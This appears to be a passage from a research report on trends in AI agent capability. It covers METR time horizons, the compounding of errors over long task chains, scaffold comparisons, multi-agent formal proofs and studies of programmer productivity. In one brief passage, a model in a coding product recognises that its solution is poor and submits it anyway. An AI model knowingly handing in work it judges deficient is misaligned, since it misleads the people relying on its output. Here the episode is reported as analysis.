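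The reanalysis also claimed that METR overstated its 80% horizons roughly tenfold. Tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty, so a model may succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty but much less often on a randomly chosen one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis put the horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen ones, compared with METR's 15. METR's staff replied that their fit already includes all the tasks at each length, hard ones too, and the author withdrew the claim that METR used the average-difficulty definition. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's figures for recent models. The reanalysis probably got a different result because it treated experts' estimates of task length the same way as measured times. Switching definitions delayed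 the forecast date for one-month tasks by 11 to 20 months, but over the long run the choice of curve changes the forecasts more.

### Which claims the data can bear

Some findings do not depend on the choice of scale. The models of 2026 are better than those of 2024 on any scale that keeps models in the same order. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into an exponential, but it cannot remove a sudden change of slope. The speed-up around 2024 is therefore harder to dismiss as an effect of the scale than the overall upward curve of METR's chart, unless the scale has a break at the same place. METR's scale is irregular between 2 and 30 minutes, but horizons kept growing quickly after the leading models had passed 30 minutes.

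The data also support a fairly narrow range for the pace of progress since 2023, but only for the length of software tasks. METR's interval for the doubling time, about 3.5 to 5.3 months, is close to the 3.7 to 5.1 months in the Bayesian reanalysis assuming steady growth. The two estimates share most of their data, so a bias in METR's tasks would affect both.

The horizon of any single model is much weaker evidence. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5, but the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.5 reached 12 hours and the one for Opus 4.6 began at 5 hours, so the size of the improvement is largely guesswork. Claims that progress has just sped up or stalled usually depend on one or two such improvements.

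Steady and accelerating growth may become easier to tell apart. In the Bayesian reanalysis, the curve with a squared term reaches one-month tasks in November 2027, ten months before the straight line. The straight line, which has a doubling time of 4.3 months, would at that point be at about a fifth of that length. The gap would be visible even if each measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, provided that METR or someone else has by then built and timed enough tasks that take people a month.

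## How much of the gain comes from tools and from chaining agents

METR's time horizons measure a model and its scaffold together, so part of their growth could come from better scaffolds. That part of the growth might stop once developers have found the good ones.

### Inside a coding agent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that crashes when it opens an empty file. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of commands it can use. The model replies with a command, such as a search for the function that opens files, and the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the model's next input. In the same way, the model views the function, edits it, runs the program on an empty file and reads any error message. The loop continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time or text.

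In a February note, METR (2026) explains how common scaffolds differ. ReAct, one of the two that METR mostly uses, is little more than a simple loop. The other, Triframe, makes several calls to the model before each action. One call suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and a final group rates the proposals against each other. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both companies' products come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

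Each addition to the loop deals with a different cause of failure. Search helps a model find the few relevant files in a project too large to read in full. Tests show whether a change works, which a model can't always tell by rereading its own code. Written notes keep facts that no longer fit in the text a model can take in at once. Retries help when a failure was partly bad luck. A second model, or a second call to the same one, can catch mistakes that the tests miss. Parallel agents save time when the work can be split up, and they can try several solutions to the same problem.

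### The arithmetic of long chains

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The chain that it completes half the time is therefore

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps long. The table shows how quickly this length grows as accuracy approaches 100%.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chain completed half the time |
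|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

When a model's accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a single-step test improves by less than one point, but the chain of steps it can complete at a given success rate becomes ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this to explain how progress can look slow on short tests while time horizons grow exponentially. Each doubling of the horizon requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before, so the horizon can keep doubling at regular intervals while the accuracy gains shrink.

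The formula assumes the agent never corrects a mistake. Checking can change the result a great deal, depending on how good the checker is and whether the agent does better on a second try. The next table starts from 99% accuracy and allows one retry whenever the checker finds an error.

| Checking | Errors left per step | Chain completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 69 steps |
| Finds 90% of errors, but the agent repeats half of them | 0.55% | 126 steps |
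| Finds 90% of errors, and retries are 99% accurate | 0.11% | 636 steps |
| Finds all errors, and retries are 99% accurate | 0.01% | 6,931 steps |

A checker that also rejects correct work can shorten the chain, because the agent may replace a good step with a bad one. If the checker in the third row rejected 5% of correct steps, the chain would shrink from 636 steps to about 440.

Retrying the whole task helps much less than checking each step. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step makes four complete attempts, and a perfect test at the end picks out any success, it has an even chance of completing 183 steps. This takes four times as many model calls as a single attempt. Checking every step only roughly doubles the number of calls, and even with the imperfect checker in the third row, the agent can complete a chain more than three times as long.

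### What happens when models execute long chains

Sinha and colleagues tested long chains directly, with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, fell below a 50% chance of a perfect record within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

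The models did worse because their accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varying the share that were wrong. The more errors a model saw in these answers, the more new ones it made at turn 100. Larger models handled long, error-free histories better, but seeing mistakes still made them less accurate. Removing earlier turns from the input reduced the problem, while asking models to check their answers didn't fully solve it.

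Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Even very large models failed to add more than about six numbers without it, while GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, those results would imply per-step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A short test would hardly distinguish the three models, although GPT-5 could handle a chain 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could.

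The experiment's task, adding numbers, is much simpler than writing software, where an agent has to choose among many possible actions and can often undo a mistake. Long projects require better execution, but that alone is not enough. The experiment is most useful for comparing ways to improve execution. Having models answer several times and taking the most common answer lengthened the chain only slightly, while training them to reason lengthened it enormously.

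### Ord's half-life and its revision

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the arithmetic of chains to METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a human. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

where H is the 50% time horizon. H works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

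The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, or ln(0.8)/ln(0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues generally found ratios of 0.17 to 0.25, so the gap between the two horizons is consistently wider than the model predicts.

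The human results departed further from a constant failure rate. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, their success rate at 12 hours would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. Ord gives the prediction as 6.25% because he halved the success rate with each doubling of task length, when he should have squared it. People therefore exceeded the constant-rate prediction by more than the paper reports.

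By February 2026 Ord had abandoned the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had added one parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

At k = 1 this is the half-life model, and when k is below 1 the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and mostly near 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. If k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, so METR's range falls between the two models' predictions.

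The value of k matters much more when work has to be reliable. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the half-life model would give a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes, but a k of 0.6 would give less than a minute and a half. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and, Ord notes, gives 99% horizons about twenty times as long. Ord therefore considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

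A failure rate that falls as attempts go on might mean that agents recover from mistakes, but it can also arise when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent rarely fails on some tasks and almost always fails early on others. The attempts that last longer are then mostly at easy tasks, so the average failure rate drops even if the agent never corrects a mistake. GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours suggest that this happens. Retrying could help only with the one-third of those tasks on which its results were mixed.

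Such a mixture could also explain why METR's data and the running-total experiment lead to opposite conclusions. Every step of a running total is about equally hard, so Sinha and colleagues could see accuracy fall within a single task. METR's curves combine tasks of very different difficulty, which can hide the same decline.

### Changing the scaffold while keeping the model

The most direct way to measure a scaffold's contribution is to run the same model in different scaffolds. In its February note, METR compared its own scaffolds with the products that AI companies build for programmers. It ran Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex, then repeatedly drew random samples of the results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

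Some failures suggested that the products were poorly suited to the test. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once identified its solution as poor at the last step of a four-step plan but submitted it anyway. Companies design these products for people who check the work and give new instructions, whereas METR's agents work alone. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Claude Code adds nothing for a programmer. Time-horizon estimates are also too noisy to reveal small differences, so the comparison can't rule out a moderate advantage.

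In January 2026, METR switched its evaluation software from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested five models on the original tasks in both systems.

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
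| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, which METR takes as evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its instructions. GPT-4o had the largest gap, a factor of 1.5. When METR repeated the comparison with three of the models on its larger collection of tasks, their horizons were almost the same in both systems.

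Recent growth in time horizons on METR's tasks came mainly from the models. In the table, switching systems changed the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 by less than 10%, while replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5, released nine months later, multiplied the horizon by about five in either system. This doesn't show that scaffolds are unimportant, because every model in the table ran in a competent one.

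A poor scaffold can hide much of what a model can do. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a low-effort setup and 62.2% with a high-effort one. Starace also tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, using three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop. The second had the model write a complete plan before a fresh call carried it out. The third used separate calls to plan, act and review progress.

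The results didn't support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, but only 6 points for GPT-5.5. The three-role scaffold beat ReAct for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's.

The 28-point gap probably overstates the benefit of a better-organised loop. It excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points when those attempts count as failures. Starace also gave the ReAct loop a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the scaffolds differed in their tools as well as their organisation. The models' reasoning modes were also switched off, so a scaffold that makes a model plan in writing may partly replace the reasoning that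 users would normally turn on.

For trends over time, whether scaffolds change the ranking of models matters more than whether they change the scores. Starace cites another 2026 comparison of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which scores shifted with the scaffold but the ranking stayed stable. A poor choice of scaffold can therefore make a single score misleading without creating an upward trend across many models.

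### A thousand agents on one proof

Teams of agents have produced work far larger than anything in METR's collection. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, and the agents' task was to rewrite the argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of agents worked for 11 days and wrote about six billion output tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce) and 13 million lines of Lean.

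The project's success depended on the scaffold. Anthropic reports that in early attempts the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, says it is built around a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents could see which statements were ready to prove, work on them in parallel and search for results that others had finished. Peng's only mathematical guidance was occasional instructions about priorities.

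Two months later Anthropic repeated the feat with 1,000 agents (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The agents used ordinary programming tools and a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes, this time without Prove2Me or guidance from a researcher. One agent led the project and assigned work to the other 999.

| | September run | November run |
|---|---|---|
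| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time taken | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Shared database, one lead agent |
| Human direction | Occasional instructions on priorities | None during the run |

The November team finished about nine times faster, but it also had a head start. Anthropic gave it a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the September team had proved. The model had also changed, from one roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 to an early version of Fable 5.2. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of the model, the larger team and the head start.

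Scaling up the team also took ordinary engineering. Martin reports that when the agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Anthropic therefore gave each of the 1,000 agents a separate virtual machine. Its software also sent the lead agent 19 messages that reminded it how much time remained and encouraged it to keep going.

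Computer-checked mathematics is close to the best case for chaining agents. Lean rejects invalid steps, like the perfect checker in the table above, so a mistake wastes time but doesn't spoil later work. Each proved statement is also a finished part that other agents can use without reading its proof. Results from these mathematics projects don't translate directly into time horizons, because the horizon refers to work that people can't easily divide. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

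Other projects have relied on more human direction. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published arguments. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and reproduces the plan the agents received at the start.

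Agent teams have also built software when a computer could check the result. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Compiling Linux was a clear test of success, which many commercial projects lack.

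Agents are harder to coordinate without a clear division of labour. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with defined requests and results, and do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no hierarchy. The Fermat team avoided much of this difficulty by having one leader and a list of precisely stated results to prove.

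### Whether the gains run out

If a scaffold multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount, it raises the trend line once and leaves its slope unchanged. A scaffold that tripled horizons would add 1.6 doublings, or about six months of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported. Once everyone had adopted it, further growth would have to come from better models or another scaffold.

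Some of the evidence fits this description. Once a model has a working loop, the extra features of Claude Code and Codex add little on METR's tasks. Better models can also make parts of a scaffold unnecessary. Sinha and colleagues reduced one weakness by deleting a model's earlier answers, but models that had learned to reason didn't need this. The second Fermat team succeeded without Prove2Me, partly because it could use the first team's results.

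Other evidence suggests that better models get more out of the same tools. In preliminary tests, METR found that Opus 4.5 did better with the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so a scaffold's benefit depends on the model in it. Companies also train models to use tools, and they adapt their products to particular models. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story and therefore partly advertising, describes how the software company Cognition bet early on agents that would run in the cloud for hours, but the models available in its first year were not good enough to make that work.

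Checking shows how models and tools could reinforce each other. Suppose an agent makes an error on a share ε of its steps, and the same model, acting as a checker, misses a share m of those errors. If retries almost always succeed, the chain completed half the time is about

n = 0.69 / (ε · m)

steps long. A new model that halves both shares makes the chain four times as long, whereas without a checker it would only double. If both shares halved every seven months, the chain would double every three and a half. This resembles the change in METR's trend, but the resemblance proves little without separate measurements of ε and m. In practice m may improve more slowly, because a model is likely to miss the kinds of mistakes that it tends to make.

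Even under these favourable assumptions, adding a checker raises the growth rate only once. The chain then grows at a constant rate, and only while the models keep improving. Tools can therefore add to exponential growth in what agents do, but the comparisons with a fixed model give little reason to think that tools could sustain it alone. A programmer who switches from copying code out of a chat window to using an agent gets the benefit of the loop all at once, and later gains depend on better models.

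## Whether programmers' productivity gains have levelled off

Programmers are still producing more code as models improve, but the amount of finished software has grown much less. People who report a plateau are often measuring a different stage of the work from those who report rapid growth. The quality of their evidence also varies widely, from randomised trials to surveys that ask programmers how much time they think they save.

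### Two randomised trials

In a randomised trial, AI is allowed on a random selection of tasks, so programmers can't reserve it for those where it helps most. METR ran its first such trial between February and June 2025, with sixteen experienced developers working on their own mature open-source projects, according to the research review *Vibe Coding* (2026). Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

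The 19% figure is out of date because it describes models from the period of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour, compared with up to 27 hours for the best public models of November 2026. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what METR measured is still relevant, because many later claims about productivity rely on programmers' own reports.

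METR started a second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% shorter to 9% longer), though both intervals include zero.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR considers these estimates unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore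 missed many of the developers and tasks for which AI would have saved the most time.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took, because developers could work on something else while an agent ran, and some ran several agents at once. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were gaining more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

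In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a blogger who writes as TFD tried to estimate the effect of the missing tasks. TFD found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled these high cases, which raised the overall speedup to 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speedup, so accounting for the missing tasks and developers could turn a small effect into a moderate one but would not by itself turn it into a doubling.

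### From commits to releases

To get larger samples, researchers have to give up randomisation and study what programmers do when they choose their own tools. Much of this work uses records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. These records include commits, which are saved sets of changes; pull requests, which are requests for colleagues to review changes and merge them into the project; and releases, which are packaged versions of the software with a version number and a list of changes.

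Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI tools. They matched each one with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. They divide the tools into autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents, which the programmer supervises, and autonomous agents, which complete an assigned task alone. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

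| Measure of weekly activity | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | About 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | About 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | About 150% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | About 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | About 30% |

The combined figures are sums of the separate effects. Autocomplete alone increases commits by about 40%, interactive agents bring the total increase to about 140%, and autonomous agents bring it to about 180%. The autocomplete estimate comes from developers who subscribed in 2022 and the agent estimates come from developers who started using agents in 2025, so the study did not follow any one group through all three steps.

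In the last two rows, "projects" are the distinct public repositories a developer contributed to in a week, so they measure how widely people work, not how many projects they finish. The 30% rise in releases leaves out autonomous agents because they cannot publish releases themselves. Without them, commits rose about 145%, so the gain in releases is still much smaller than the gain in commits. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while users of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex published hardly any more.

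An average of percentage gains can misstate the growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Demirer and colleagues found that interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active. The average gain of 109% therefore overstates the growth in total commits.

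Another reason to discount the figures somewhat is that people tend to take up a new tool when they are about to be busy, which would raise their commits anyway. To see how much this mattered, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular non-AI programming tool. Commits settled about 23% higher after adoption. Even if none of that increase came from Docker itself, it is far smaller than the 109% increase for interactive agents.

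The gains from autocomplete shrank over time, while those from Claude Code fell and then rose. After developers took up autocomplete in 2022, commits were 61% higher in the first ten weeks, 40% higher in the next ten and 36% higher in the ten after that. The model behind the tool hardly changed in that time. For Claude Code, the increases over the same periods after adoption were 186%, 140% and 199%. Among people who adopted it within three weeks of its launch, the effect fell and then steadied while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models caused the rise, since experience alone had not produced one among the autocomplete users. A programmer who reported a plateau with Claude Code in the autumn of 2025 could therefore have been right at the time, even though the gains rose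 again a few months later.

More software has also reached the public. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on the Google Play Store had long been declining, but they recovered from a low of about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. Total use of the new apps in their first three months did not rise on either store, however, and the share of Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time and attention to give them. The data can't be used to tell which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses.

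### Gains inside companies

Company records cover that missing part of the industry, and two studies published in July 2026 include the period of stronger agents. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimated that Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early January merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. These engineers had already had AI in their code editors for years, so the 24% was in addition to any gain from those older tools.

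The effect was 29% in February and 20% in March and April. The intervals overlap so much that Murphy-Hill and colleagues detected no decline, but they can't rule out a substantial one. An earlier study of the coding tool Cursor in open-source projects found a boost that had disappeared by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the 2026 agents are better. They work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their choices.

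In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a second company told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and found that the average number per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not reached the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

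AI accounts for only part of that rise. When He and colleagues compared each developer only with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of AI's effect was a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though those methods probably attribute some of AI's growing effect to general changes over time. The company placed no limit on AI use and encouraged experiments, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

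For the average developer, the gain levelled off after the first month of use. It was 32% after three months, 27% after six and 41% after nine. But the company's output kept growing as people used AI more heavily. The quarter of developers who used it most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. This doesn't prove that heavier use caused the larger gains, because productive people may use AI more. Heavier use was also expensive. Spending on Claude Code per developer grew about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer grew 1.7-fold.

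He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after the release of Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, which seems to contradict the jump that Demirer and colleagues saw. But the test was weak, because it compared people who used AI with people who didn't, and after Opus 4.6 only 36 developers at the company were still working without AI. The comparison would also miss any benefit that non-users got indirectly from a new model, for instance through automated code review.

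### The reported plateau

The best-known claim of a plateau comes from DX, a company that sells software for measuring developers' productivity. DX has a commercial interest in persuading firms that they must measure how their teams work as well as buy AI tools, but its data are extensive. ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI* reports a talk in early 2026 by Laura Tacho, DX's chief technology officer, who drew on a survey of 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies. The developers said AI saved them about four hours a week, the same as in the second quarter of 2025. Meanwhile, the share of production code written by AI rose from 22% to 27% over one quarter.

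Tacho also said that productivity had risen by about 10% when AI first spread and had stayed there. Others have repeated this figure as a 10% rise in pull requests, but ShiftMag does not define it. DX's own newsletter reports a 7.8% increase in pull requests at the median organisation. The four hours saved are consistent with a productivity gain of about 10%, since saving four hours in a 40-hour week would let someone do about 11% more.

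Engineering Enablement's *The AI efficiency plateau*, published by DX, follows individual developers at more than 500 companies between May 2025 and April 2026. Of those who reached the highest band of time savings, six hours a week or more, 66% later reported smaller savings. DX suggests that developers may run out of easy tasks, lose the saved time to delays elsewhere, or start to compare their speed with recent months and forget how long the work took before AI.

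The 66% is weaker evidence of decline than it seems, because DX selected people at their peak. Suppose each developer's estimate is random, and equally likely to be three, five or seven hours each quarter. Two-thirds of those who say seven hours in one quarter would say less in the next, even though their work hadn't changed. DX also found that 31% of developers who began in the lowest band reached the highest. The flat average of about four hours is better evidence of a plateau, but it relies on developers' own estimates.

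Other self-reports show no plateau. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how AI had changed the value of their work as well as its speed, because people often use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. On one of the value questions, respondents put the multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

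Those answers imply that growth is continuing but slowing, from 54% in the past year to 25% in the next. The estimates may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, so the sample leans towards enthusiasts. METR's own staff, who know how wrong developers were in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. DX's results for a broad sample of employees and METR's for heavy users could both be roughly accurate for the people surveyed.

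Epoch AI examined the work itself instead of relying on self-reports. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce, without AI, each of 7,524 pull requests merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It then added up the estimated hours for each day each of the 41 core contributors worked.

| Quarter | Days of work examined | Worth 12 hours or more | Worth 24 hours or more |
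|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (part) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (part) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No engineer could do 24 hours' work by hand in a day, so the last column is a sign of substantial help from AI. The 2% at the start represents just two days of work, so the later quarters are a better comparison. The percentage changed little in late 2025, then rose steeply, with no levelling off by June 2026. But on three days out of four, contributors still produced less than 12 hours' worth of work.

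Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have skipped some of this work or done it more simply. On the median pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Errors in these estimates would affect the level of time savings more than the trend, unless the three models overestimate the time saved on the kind of code that newer models write.

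### Why faster coding stops helping

The earlier example of a programmer who spends 40% of the week writing code follows a general formula. If coding takes up a fraction f of the work and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out how much faster a program would run on several processors. If coding is 30% of the work, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole job 1.37 times. However fast coding gets, the whole job can't speed up more than 1.43 times (1/0.7). The table shows the overall speedup as coding speed keeps doubling.

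| Coding speed | Speed of the whole job | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 1.18 | 18% |
| 4 | 1.29 | 10% |
| 8 | 1.36 | 5% |
| 16 | 1.39 | 3% |
| No limit | 1.43 | |

If coding speed doubled every four months, about two-thirds of the possible gain would arrive within the first eight months.

The company records suggest that faster coding can slow the rest of the work, which the formula treats as unchanged. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity but the gains did not fully carry over to software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted into May 2026, but review time,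 bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than those gains.

Slower review can cancel much of the benefit. Suppose review took up 20% of the original work and AI-written code takes 50% longer to review. The tenfold increase in coding speed then makes the whole job only 1.2 times as fast, instead of 1.37 times.

Demirer and colleagues built a model of this process in which each stage, from lines of code up to releases, combines the output of the stage before with human effort. An important number in the model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for too little of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimated it at 0.25 from the autocomplete data, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human review. With this value, and with 75%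 of the weight on the earlier stage, a gain by a factor A at one stage becomes a gain at the next stage of

(0.75 · A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If A is infinite, the result is 1.59. Applying the formula over all five steps from lines of code to releases gives 1.09. In this model, a tool that produced unlimited code at no cost, and did nothing else, would raise releases by only 9%.

If the model is right, interactive agents must have helped with later stages too, because they raised releases by about 20%. The model is very simplified and assumes that each stage behaves the same way and that people don't shift their time from coding to review. Demirer and colleagues present the result as suggestive. Still, it helps explain why autocomplete users wrote much more code but released little more software.

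### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

A strict bottleneck of this kind is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers had spent half their time coding and could use code only in fixed proportion to their other work, even instant coding would at most have doubled their output of both. Either they found uses for much more code per project, or much of the new code was worth less than the old.

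Kwa, the METR researcher who was first author of the original time-horizon study, used the eightfold figure to estimate how much more research each person produced. This is a personal estimate with which others at METR disagree. The simplest version is

U = M^β

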